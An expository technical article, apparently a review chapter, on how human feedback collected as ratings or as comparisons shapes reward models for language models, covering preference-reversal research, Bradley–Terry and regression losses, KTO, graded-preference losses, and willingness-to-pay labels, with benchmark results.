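Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are harder than others to judge without a comparison. The participants were students at the university that had awarded the grades, so they knew that 4.9 was excellent. They had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw a candidate who had written only 10. When Hsee asked how well they could judge each attribute, on a scale from 1 to 4, the averages were 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience. An attribute that is hard to judge alone therefore has more influence when people see the options together.

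The same thing could happen with the paracetamol answers. Answer B gives the correct limit in one sentence, and a rater who sees it alone may not notice that it lacks a warning about cold remedies. The omission becomes obvious when the rater also sees answer A, which includes the warning. If A also had two spelling mistakes, which are easy to notice whether the answers are shown alone or together, it could get a lower single rating than B and still win the comparison.

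If an experiment changes both whether people see options together or separately and whether they choose or rate, it can't show which change matters. In a study that Hsee and colleagues review, participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour over money. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When participants chose between the two, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues has the same limitation.

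*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* describes experiments that separately varied whether people chose a gamble or named a selling price, and whether they saw the gambles in pairs or one at a time. People preferred the riskier gambles when they saw them one at a time and the safer ones when they saw them in pairs, whether they were choosing or pricing. This supports the idea that preferences depend more on whether people see the options together than on whether they give a number. Gambles are much simpler than paragraphs of text, though, and nobody seems to have run an experiment that varies both factors separately with language model responses.

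The difference between seeing responses one at a time and seeing them side by side is a matter of degree. A rater who scores several responses to the same prompt can remember the earlier ones, so the later ratings are partly comparisons. Background knowledge can have a similar effect. Hsee and colleagues describe two applicants with admission test scores of 590 and 610. Someone who knows nothing about the test may find them equally good when seeing one at a time, but someone who knows that the average is 600 will see that one is below average and the other above. Showing raters examples of weak, typical and excellent responses might therefore bring single ratings closer to comparisons.

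### Which judgment to trust

The experiments show that people's judgments change, but not which judgment is correct. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, says it is still unclear whether either judgment is reliable.

People can misjudge an option when they see it alone. Hsee (1998) had people judge two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only one set judged the smaller set more favourably, even though the owner of the larger set could throw away the broken pieces and still have more. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Raters who see one response at a time could similarly undervalue a long answer with a few clumsy sentences, although a reader can't always discard the bad parts of a text, especially a false statement that looks true.

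The visible differences that sway comparisons may hardly matter in use. For example, a user who sees only an answer without a heading might not notice that it lacks one. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* gives Hsee's example of a presidential election, in which voters compare the candidates with each other but later judge the winner alone. Language model users are usually like voters after the election, since they see only one response.

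Comparisons are usually better for deciding which response a model should learn to write, because they reveal qualities, such as completeness, that affect users even when they can't tell that something is missing. Someone who reads only answer B may be satisfied with it and still take a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. Single ratings are better for predicting how satisfied users will be, because the rater, like the user, sees only one response. Single ratings are also more useful for checking whether a response follows a list of rules, as the "peeling" example suggests.

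Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that ratings and choices may not reveal a settled preference the person already held, particularly on questions of value. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people compare texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This makes it hard to treat a comparison as a firm commitment to one text, though the participants may have had good reasons when they chose and then forgotten them.

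### How the format changes the winner of an evaluation

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the feedback format affects the finished system. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People then judged the picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and comparisons, with a tie counted as half a win.

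When people made comparisons, Alpaca-7B without a reward model had a win rate of 33.9%. Picking responses with the reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people gave ratings instead, the order of the two systems changed:

| How people judged the responses | Gain in win rate from training on ratings | Gain in win rate from training on comparisons |
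|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Each system did better in the format that had produced its training data. But the human results are too uncertain to establish this on their own. Bansal and colleagues show 95% confidence intervals only as bars on a chart. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, and the difference between two systems has one of about 6 points if the errors are independent. The comparison-trained system's lead of 5.9 points is therefore on the borderline, and the rating-trained system's lead of 0.7 points could easily be chance. (Using the same prompts for both systems may make the true margins somewhat smaller.)

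The stronger evidence is that the pattern came back when the researchers changed the setup and used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge:

| Setup | Judged by comparisons: trained on ratings / on comparisons | Judged by ratings: trained on ratings / on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller reward model of a different type | 43.9% / 47.3% | 47.7% / 42.0% |
| The same, with the ratings first turned into pairs | 45.0% / 47.3% | 46.0% / 42.0% |
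| Alpaca-7B trained further on the picked responses | 42.0% / 43.3% | 44.0% / 43.0% |

Once the ratings were turned into pairs, both reward models learned from winners and losers through the same formula, so the formula can't explain the difference. The cause seems to be the judgments themselves. If raters favour a certain quality when they compare responses, a reward model trained on those comparisons will learn to score that quality higher, and new raters who compare the resulting responses will favour it again.

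These tests aren't independent, because they share the same prompts, source of training data and judge. The differences in the last row are also only about a point. The judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, was evaluating systems trained on its own earlier judgments, which may have strengthened the effect. Still, a developer who uses comparisons for both training and evaluation could overestimate how much a model has improved. In the human evaluation, the system trained on comparisons gained 11.2 points when people compared its responses, but only 4.3 when they rated them.

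## How comparisons and ratings are turned into a reward model

A reward model usually starts as a trained language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs one number, the score. They then choose a loss, a formula that measures how badly the scores fit the raters' judgments, and adjust the model in small steps to reduce it. The choice of loss determines which parts of a judgment affect the reward model. Under the most common loss, for example, "slightly better" and "much better" have the same effect.

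### The loss for comparisons

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a rater's actual choice is σ(d), where σ is the logistic function and d is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. If the raters' choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign means that smaller is better. The loss for one pair is therefore:

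−log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the chosen response leads by 1, 0.05 if it leads by 3, and 3.05 if it trails by 3. How hard training pushes the two scores apart depends on the size of the loss's slope, 1 − σ(d), which is the probability the reward model gives to the rejected response being better. The push is 0.95 when the chosen response trails by 3, 0.27 when it leads by 1, and 0.05 when it leads by 3. Training therefore pushes hardest on pairs the model ranks wrongly, but it also keeps widening the gap in pairs the model ranks correctly.

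Adding a number k to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the loss, because the difference (chosen + k) − (rejected + k) is still chosen − rejected. The value of k can be different for each prompt.

This does no harm when a developer only wants the best of several responses to one prompt, but it makes a single score hard to interpret. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored the responses in a benchmark from about −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. So a developer who wants to remove poor responses from a training set can't simply set a minimum score with such a model.

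This loss works even though a response in a training set typically appears in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with Arena, where 130 language models had on average taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons each. One comparison is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, but a reward model calculates scores from the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar responses.

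Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a neural network trained this way recovers the true differences between scores. The proof assumes that each response has one true score, that each rater's view of it is biased, and that the difference between a rater's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. The proof also suggests comparing responses that are fairly close in quality. When one response nearly always wins, a tiny error in the probability becomes a large error in the score difference. For example, a 99% chance of winning corresponds to a difference of 4.6, and 99.9% to 6.9.

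### The loss for ratings

A regression reward model learns from the squared error:

(score − rating)²

The loss is the squared difference between the model's score and the raters' score, so for a response rated 5, a score of 4 gives a loss of 1 and a score of 2 gives a loss of 9. If the model gives several responses the same score, their total loss is lowest when that score is the average of their ratings. Adding a constant to every score changes the loss, so the scores stay on the raters' scale. In the HelpSteer2 data, where ratings run from 0 to 4, a score near 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* therefore recommends regression models for filtering training data by a minimum score.

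Minimizing the squared error fits the reward model to the ratings as given, including their flaws. It treats every step on the scale as the same size. If stricter raters happened to judge the poems in a dataset, the model would learn to score poems lower than other responses.

Squared error can also be lower for a reward model that gets the order wrong. Suppose raters gave A a 6 and B a 5. One reward model scores them 5.4 and 5.6, which reverses the order, but its total squared error is only 0.72. Another scores them 8 and 7, which is the right order with the right gap, but its total squared error is 8. The Bradley–Terry loss would be lower for the second model.

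### The loss for a thumbs up or down

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains the language model directly on thumbs up and thumbs down, without a reward model. It starts from a quantity r, the logarithm of how much more likely the language model now is to write the response than it was before this training. If r is above 0, the response has become more likely. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the value that KTO assigns to each response:

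- Thumbs up: λ₁ × σ(β(r − z))
- Thumbs down: λ₂ × σ(β(z − r))

The loss is the weight, λ₁ or λ₂, minus this value. Minimizing the loss makes approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The reference point z separates gains from losses, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. The two weights let a developer count one kind of label more heavily, which is useful when users rarely click thumbs down. The form comes from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described people as judging outcomes by gains and losses from a reference point and giving losses more weight.

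Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, KTO learns little from very surprising labels. With β and the weights set to 1, the size of its gradient with respect to r is 0.25 when r equals z, but under 0.05 when r is 3 above or below z. A thumbs up for a response that the model has become very unlikely to produce therefore has almost no effect. This limits the damage from accidental clicks, but it also slows learning when the surprising label is right. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes KTO as logistic regression, the standard way to learn from yes-or-no labels, with this damping and the unequal weights added.

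*KTO* (2024) introduces a method that, in the paper's own experiments, did as well as or better than methods that learn from pairs. The paper also concludes that no single loss is best in every setting.

Developers can also split a comparison into two separate labels. Sun and colleagues label every winner as a positive example and every loser as a negative one, train an ordinary classifier to tell them apart, and use its output as the score. They argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order and needn't predict how often one beats another. The right order is enough for picking the best of several samples, but reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the scores.

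Splitting pairs loses some information. If a rater preferred answer A to answer B, then B counts as a negative example, even though it is correct and would have been a positive example next to the overdose in answer C. Yet the classifiers did better than models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss in most of Sun and colleagues' roughly 12,000 training runs. The Bradley–Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but human labels are probably noisier than that, judging by how often raters disagree. In these runs, existing reward models supplied the labels instead of human raters, and the models being trained were small and took a fixed numerical summary of each text as input. The result may not hold for a large reward model trained on human judgments.

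### Four ways to use "much better"

The plain Bradley–Terry loss does not use the grade in a graded comparison, but developers have modified the loss in several ways so that it does.

For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the loss, making it −log σ(d − m), where d is the preferred response's score minus the other's and m depends on the grade. One version set m to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest grade. A "significantly better" response must therefore score 3 points higher than the other before the loss falls to the value that the plain loss, −log σ(d), has when the scores are tied.

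*HelpSteer2-Preference* instead multiplies the whole loss by the grade m, giving −m × log σ(d). A "much better" pair therefore counts as if it appeared in the dataset three times. This weighting also reduces the influence of rater errors, which are probably most common among slight preferences.

Soft labels turn the grade into a probability p that the chosen response is really better. The loss is −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d), and p might be 0.95 for the strongest grade and 0.65 for the weakest. Unlike the plain loss, this loss is smallest at a particular score gap d, which is 2.9 for a p of 0.95 and 0.6 for a p of 0.65. If the gap grows beyond that, training shrinks it.

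To see how these differ, take a pair that a rater marked "much better". The table gives the loss when the reward model already has the right winner by a gap of 1, and then the push at three different gaps:

| Loss | Loss at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of −3 | Push at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Margin of 3 | 2.13 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
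| Scaled by 3 | 0.94 | 2.86 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

With the plain loss, the reward model learns little more from this pair because it already scores the preferred response higher. With a margin, training keeps widening the gap between the two scores well past 3. Scaling has its largest effect on pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, where it pushes the scores nearly three times as hard as a margin does. *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that the high margin loss of 2.13 could move the model away from a correct prediction. But on this pair the margin loss still pushes toward a wider gap, and only slightly harder than scaling does, so any harm would have to come from the model learning less from other pairs.

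Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose all these numbers by hand and that the formulas don't describe how a rater picks a grade. In their alternative, the model learns thresholds that divide the possible gaps into ranges, one for each grade. They assume that a rater perceives the true gap plus logistic noise and reports the grade whose range contains the result.

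Suppose "slightly better" starts at 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3, with a tie between −0.5 and 0.5. For a true gap of 1, the model predicts "much better" 12% of the time, "better" 26%, "slightly better" 24%, a tie 20%, and a win for the other response 18%. The loss is the negative log of the probability of the grade the rater gave. For "much better" this is 2.13, the same as with a margin of 3, because for the strongest grade the formula reduces to a margin loss with the top threshold as the margin.

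The two losses differ on the weaker grades. If the reward model gives a pair marked "slightly better" a gap of 5, the loss with a margin of 1 is only 0.02, but the loss with these thresholds is 4.0, because the thresholds also penalize gaps that are too large for the grade.

When a reward model learns its thresholds along with its scores, both can grow without limit. If the model fits all the grades in its training data, multiplying every score and threshold by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty for large thresholds.

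### Why finer labels should help

Developers often collect graded preferences but discard some of the grade information. For Llama 3, Meta's raters used four grades, but the developers treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same in training and dropped comparisons with the other two grades. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that this wastes information and give a theoretical reason to keep the grades as soft labels.

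Suppose 80% of the population would prefer one response to another. If raters can only label it a win (1) or a loss (0), a randomly chosen rater gives a 1 with probability 0.8. If they can also label it a tie (0.5), they could give 60% wins and 40% ties, which also averages 0.8. The average training loss is the same in both cases, but the variance of the labels falls from 0.16 to 0.06. With labels at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, it could be as low as 0.01.

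Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels of this kind reduce, or at least don't increase, the Rademacher complexity of the learning problem, which measures how well a family of models can fit pure noise. When this complexity is lower, good results on the training data are a better guarantee of good results on new data.

The theorem relies on the demanding assumption that the labels average out to the population share, whatever the number of grades. Everyone might agree, for example, that an extra warning makes answer A slightly better than answer B. The right soft label would then be 1, but converting "slightly better" to 0.75 would record a divided opinion. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. Raters would then have to guess what other people think rather than judge the response themselves.

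Their experiments satisfy the assumption by design, because a large reward model supplied the preference probabilities and the researchers drew labels from them. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, rose with the number of grades:

| Labels | Llama model, 1 billion parameters | Gemma model, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two (win or loss) | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three | 80.2% | 85.8% |
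| Five | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a third label, the tie. The differences were below one percentage point on new pairs from the same source as the training data.

A second experiment kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. Replacing half of the wins with ties changed RewardBench accuracy by about one point or less, so ties seem nearly as useful as wins. With only ties, accuracy fell to 44% and 49%, no better than guessing. A reward model can fit a dataset of ties perfectly by giving every response the same score.

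### Regression and Bradley–Terry on the same responses

Most comparisons between the two kinds of reward model are unfair, because the models learn from different prompts and responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* avoids this problem. Its raters had both rated and compared the same responses, so the researchers could train each kind of model on judgments collected in the matching format. They started every model from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama and tested it on RewardBench. The benchmark has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and a model succeeds if it scores the better one higher. The results date from October 2024:

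| Loss | From scratch | After regression on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Reward models trained from scratch performed almost equally well with regression on helpfulness and with the scaled loss. The researchers conclude that the format of the feedback matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the judgments. Plain Bradley–Terry, which ignores the grades, did worse, but so did the margin loss, even though it uses them.

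The best result in the table came from training on ratings first and then on comparisons with the scaled loss. The comparisons seem to have added something that the ratings lacked. When the researchers replaced them with pairs calculated from the ratings, the second stage gave 92.9, no better than regression alone. The reverse order, with regression after Bradley–Terry training, reached only 92.2, perhaps because regression began with scores as low as −35, while the ratings ran from 0 to 4.

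These differences are small given the uncertainty in the scores. With 2,985 equally weighted prompts, a score of 93% has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, although testing all models on the same prompts makes comparisons somewhat more precise. The researchers also chose each model's learning rate and final version by its RewardBench score, which inflates the scores and could favour some loss functions by luck. Results also varied by subject, which the overall score does not show. Plain Bradley–Terry scored higher than regression on mathematics and programming (97.9 against 95.8) but lower on safety (90.5 against 94.6).

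The choice among the three Bradley–Terry losses mattered even less when the researchers used them to train a language model directly. On AlpacaEval, the models trained with the plain, margin and scaled losses scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* also includes reward models that take both responses together and predict which is better. They scored at most 90.0, and adding the raters' written reasons to the training data made them worse. The paper's reward models did better when they scored one response at a time, though seeing two responses side by side may help a person.

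### Newer tests of the graded losses

RewardBench had little room left for improvement by October 2024, when the top model scored 94.1. Afsharrad and colleagues also used RM-Bench, a newer and harder benchmark. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which gives six settings per benchmark. Averaging their results over the six settings gives these figures:

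| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Settings with the best score, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |
| Learned thresholds, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| Learned thresholds, with a different penalty for errors | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |

The symmetric version, in which the thresholds for "A is better" mirror those for "B is better", did best overall, but an older loss beat it in four of the 12 settings. Its average lead over the best older loss was 1.8 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench, at or below the low end of the 2% to 5% that the paper claims. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the wins could be luck. The other two versions with learned thresholds did no better than scaling, so it is hard to attribute the symmetric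 version's lead to learned thresholds alone.

Scaling beats a margin on RewardBench here, as it did in the 2024 results, but a margin beats scaling on RM-Bench. The two benchmarks therefore don't support a firm ranking of the older losses. Neither table includes regression or the plain Bradley–Terry loss, so the results don't show how much the grades help.

On RM-Bench's mathematics pairs, these reward models picked the better response only 50% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the pairs the benchmark classes as hard, 34 of the 36 models did worse than guessing, and changing the loss didn't solve this. The models must be giving higher scores to something in the worse responses, perhaps length or formatting.

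Afsharrad and colleagues separately compare the symmetric version with plain Bradley–Terry in one setting. The symmetric version made 282 errors on RewardBench, and Bradley–Terry made 433. The paper also reports that the symmetric version's errors were 87% less severe, because it scored the wrong response higher by 0.5 points on average, compared with 3.8 for Bradley–Terry. That figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't put the two models' scores on a common scale. The penalty on thresholds keeps all the symmetric version's scores small, whereas nothing limits the scale of Bradley–Terry scores, so a lead of 3.8 may be modest for a model whose scores range widely.

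Learned thresholds also let a reward model predict the grade itself. According to the paper's main text, the model predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one grade about 85% of the time on HelpSteer3 validation data. On the 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, it was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one grade 72.5% of the time. Picking one of the seven grades at random would be exactly right 14% of the time.

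Models trained with the older losses did much worse on the same test, between 10.9% and 16.1%, after the researchers fitted thresholds to the trained models' scores. Overfitting may explain part of this, because the researchers trained these models for five passes over the data, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that more than one pass made Bradley–Terry models much worse on new data.

In another test, the researchers randomly shifted every grade in the training data up or down by one level. The RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original grades. They present this as robustness to noise, but it also suggests that a model can rank responses about as well without precise grades, at least on this benchmark.

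### Comparing responses to different prompts

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't require the two responses to answer the same prompt, and Sun and colleagues propose comparing responses to different prompts. Such responses usually differ more in quality than two responses to one prompt, so raters should make fewer mistakes. In their illustration, a rater who labels 67.5% of pairs correctly would get 72.5% right if the variance in quality doubled and 84.3% if it grew tenfold.

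In experiments, reward models trained on mixed pairs chose better responses than those trained on pairs from the same prompt. The benefit was largest when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality. Mixing made little difference when the two responses were the best and worst of ten. Two responses drawn at random, as in most real projects, were about as close in quality as the similar pairs.

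The raters in these experiments were again reward models, which score any response on one scale. People may find such comparisons much harder. To decide whether a poem is better than an answer about tax, a rater needs a standard for each, and comparisons were supposed to make such standards unnecessary. In the caption study, people agreed well when comparing captions of different images, but they only had to judge how well each caption fit its image.

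If people can compare responses to different prompts, those comparisons would also make Bradley–Terry scores much less arbitrary. Adding 100 to all the scores for one prompt would then change the loss, because some of those responses are paired with responses to other prompts. With enough pairs linking the prompts, the scores would be fixed except for a single constant that could be added to every score in the dataset. A poem and a tax answer that both score 3 would then be equally good in the raters' judgment, though the scores still wouldn't show whether either was acceptable.

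## Whether either format shows how much a difference matters

When two models are each better on some prompts, a developer has to decide which improvements matter more, even to satisfy just one person. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that comparisons don't carry the information needed for this. Their example has three prompts, with an invented value for each improvement:

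| Prompt | Better model | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| A medical question | X, which avoids a dangerous error | 100 |
| A second prompt | Y, which has better style | 0.2 |
| A third prompt | Y, which has better style | 0.2 |

Model Y wins two of the three comparisons, but X is far better overall, because one improvement worth 100 outweighs two worth 0.2.

### Why consistent comparisons are not enough

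Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that relies only on such comparisons can always find the model that a person would most prefer. The proof uses two models, X and Y, and two prompts. X gives the better response to the first prompt, and Y gives the better response to the second. The person making the comparisons could care more about the first prompt and prefer X overall, or care more about the second and prefer Y. The comparisons are the same either way, so a method that uses only those data must pick the same model in both cases, and it will be the wrong model in one of them.

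The same problem can arise with a single prompt, because a model doesn't write the same response every time. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a similar example from reinforcement learning. A safe action always earns 0, while a risky one has a 50% chance of winning a prize and a 50% chance of losing 10. The risky action is better on average only if the prize is larger than 10. Comparing the outcomes shows only that winning beats 0 and that 0 beats losing, so it can't show which action is better on average.

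The theorem rules out a guarantee that comparisons lead to the right model, but it doesn't establish how often they lead to the wrong one. If one available model gives the best response to every prompt, comparisons are enough. To see whether training involves trade-offs in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out pairs while they trained a model with direct preference optimization. The average loss fell, but the loss rose for 27% of the pairs. Some of those increases may have come from overfitting rather than a conflict between prompts.

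The theorem also does not cover every kind of comparison. A person who chooses between fixing the medical error and making both style improvements is still picking one of two options, but the choice shows which matters more. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking differences by size is enough to determine the scores up to a choice of zero point and unit. But such comparisons can be difficult in practice. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a rater might need weeks to decide which of two complete models is better.

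### When inconsistent choices reveal strength

The proof assumes that a person who sees the same pair again makes the same choice. Real raters sometimes reverse themselves, which can make their choices more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores equals log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the person picks the better response. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that choices with this kind of noise reveal the size of differences, while consistent choices reveal only their order. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that, with unlimited data, the noisy choices are enough to determine the best behaviour.

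If the values in the example were Bradley–Terry scores, a rater would prefer each style improvement only 55% of the time and the medical correction almost every time. A reward model that had learned these frequencies would correctly give X the higher score.

Large gaps are hard to measure this way. With a gap of 4, a rater picks the worse response about once in 56 choices, and with a gap of 8, about once in 2,980. A developer who collected 50 judgments of each pair would most likely see the worse response picked no more than once in either case. Most preference datasets contain only one judgment per pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency.

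A reward model can still learn something about frequencies from many similar pairs. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 pairs in which one answer gives a wrong dose, and raters choose the other answer in 980 of them. In another 1,000 pairs, one answer lacks a heading, and raters choose the other in 550. A model that recognizes these two kinds of flaw can learn a gap of about 3.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second, even though nobody judged any pair twice. Intermediate responses also help because gaps add up, so four steps of 2 make a total gap of 8. At each step, raters choose the lower-scoring response about once in eight comparisons, which is often enough to estimate the gap.

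When raters are nearly unanimous, these inferences become fragile, because a small change in the predicted preference for one pair can greatly change the prediction for another. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) describes two reward models trained on the same data. One predicts that response I beats response K 99.99% of the time, and the other predicts 98.01%. Both predict that K beats response J 2% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives I a 99.5% chance of beating J under the first model (the paper gives 96%) and a 50% chance under the second.

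Frequencies also measure how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Raters would prefer the corrected version nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign the two corrections about the same value.

An important difference can also split raters evenly if it is hard to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true difference by an attention factor, which is low when raters tend to miss what matters. Choices reveal only the product, so a large difference that raters mostly overlook produces the same choices as a small one that they notice. Collecting more judgments doesn't distinguish the two cases.

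Uneven attention can even put the scores in the wrong order. Xing gives an example with three options whose true values are 2, 1 and 0, which could be the paracetamol answers A, B and C. Raters might pick A over B 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time because the overdose stands out next to B's single sentence. They might pick A over C only 60% of the time, because both answers are long and well organized, which makes the wrong dose easier to miss. The majority is right about every pair, but if each pair is equally common in the data, the Bradley–Terry model scores B above A because B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%.

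Real votes don't fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly either. Xing analyzed 15,001 Arena votes between 32 models, leaving out ties, and found more cycles than chance would explain (p = 0.008), but the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote. Uneven attention could cause this misfit, but so could mixing different voters and prompts.

### What ratings add

Ratings do record something about the size of a difference, but besides having unequal steps, a 7-point scale can't record an improvement larger than six points or smaller than one. The largest improvement it can record is therefore six times the smallest, whereas the ratio in Whitfill and Slocum's example is 500. If model X gained six points on the medical question and model Y gained one point on each of seven other prompts, Y would have the higher total, 7 against 6, even if the true values were 1.4 for Y and 100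 for X.

Raters also usually score how good a response is for its prompt, without considering how much the prompt matters. On a 7-point scale, a perfect answer to a trivia question and a perfect answer about a medicine dose would both get a 7, and a useless answer to either might get a 1. Fixing either useless answer would then raise the average rating by the same amount. A 100-point slider would leave more room for large differences, but raters would still need to be told to consider the stakes.

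Graded comparisons also give some information about how strong a preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their "much better" choices at a rate that corresponds to a score gap of about 1.7 under the Bradley–Terry model, roughly twice the gap of 0.9 for "slightly better". This estimate comes from only ten people.

### Asking raters what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking for willingness to pay, which economists use to measure how much people value something. Raters first choose the better response, then enter the most they would spend to get it instead of the worse one. Dollar amounts have no top category, and five dollars is worth five times as much as one, so amounts are easier to add up across prompts than ratings.

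Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 of these judgments on pairs of responses from Arena and from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Five raters made the judgments, with one rater for each training item. The raters said that entering an amount made each judgment take about 6% to 10% longer. Whitfill and Slocum then divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation.

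To train on the amounts, they replace the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error:

(score of preferred response − score of other response − payment)²

A payment of 5 thus pushes the two scores toward a gap of exactly 5. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with accurate payments for every possible pair, this kind of training finds the model the person most prefers. The unknown constant in each prompt's scores doesn't affect this result, because it changes every model's total by the same amount. The proof assumes that each dollar is worth the same to the person and that the independence rule holds, though Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think people often break that rule.

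The payments in the study were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum argue from earlier research that hypothetical and real payments usually don't differ much. Dividing by the standard deviation would remove the error if a rater overstated every amount by the same factor, but not if the rater overstated the value of some improvements, such as those to safety, more than others. *LifeVal* (2026), a test of AI models on consumer tasks, compared people's stated willingness to pay for AI help with outside measures such as household spending and wages. The two were only moderately related, with an R² of about 0.4. That could mean that stated payments capture something distinct, as *LifeVal* suggests, or that they are noisy.

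Raters also had to put a price on answers to other people's questions. Someone who isn't about to take paracetamol may offer little for a correct dose. In one of the paper's examples of a high payment, the question was a harmless one about data structures, and the rejected response was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The rater may have based the price on how bad the response was and given little thought to what could happen to the user.

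Whitfill and Slocum also asked some raters for relative values instead of dollar amounts. They gave one reference improvement a value of 1 and had raters value all others relative to it. The final dataset includes both kinds of judgment.

### Whether payments led to better models

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so raters could realistically say which model they preferred overall. Raters also compared the responses to each prompt and entered payments. Whitfill and Slocum then checked which model each kind of data would select:

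| Data used | Preferred model selected, all 401 cases | Preferred model selected, 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Comparisons | 83.3% | 33.3% |

The percentages in the last column add up to more than 100 because either choice counted as correct when a rater liked both models equally, which must have happened in 12 of the 48 cases. In the other 36, payments selected the preferred model 32 times and comparisons 4 times. Comparisons alone therefore led to an avoidable mistake in about 8% of all cases, which suggests that the problem in the theorem is real but fairly uncommon, at least with three prompts.

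The result may be somewhat too favourable to payments. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results. Raters may also have chosen between the models by adding up the amounts they had entered for each prompt.

In a second experiment, a reward model replaced the human raters. One language model learned from the exact differences between the reward model's scores, and the other learned only which response scored higher. The first had a 50% higher average score at the end of training, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after more than 14,000. The experiment used the same kind of score for training and testing, and the labels contained no human error, so it shows how useful perfect information about preference strength could be, whereas human payments are much noisier.

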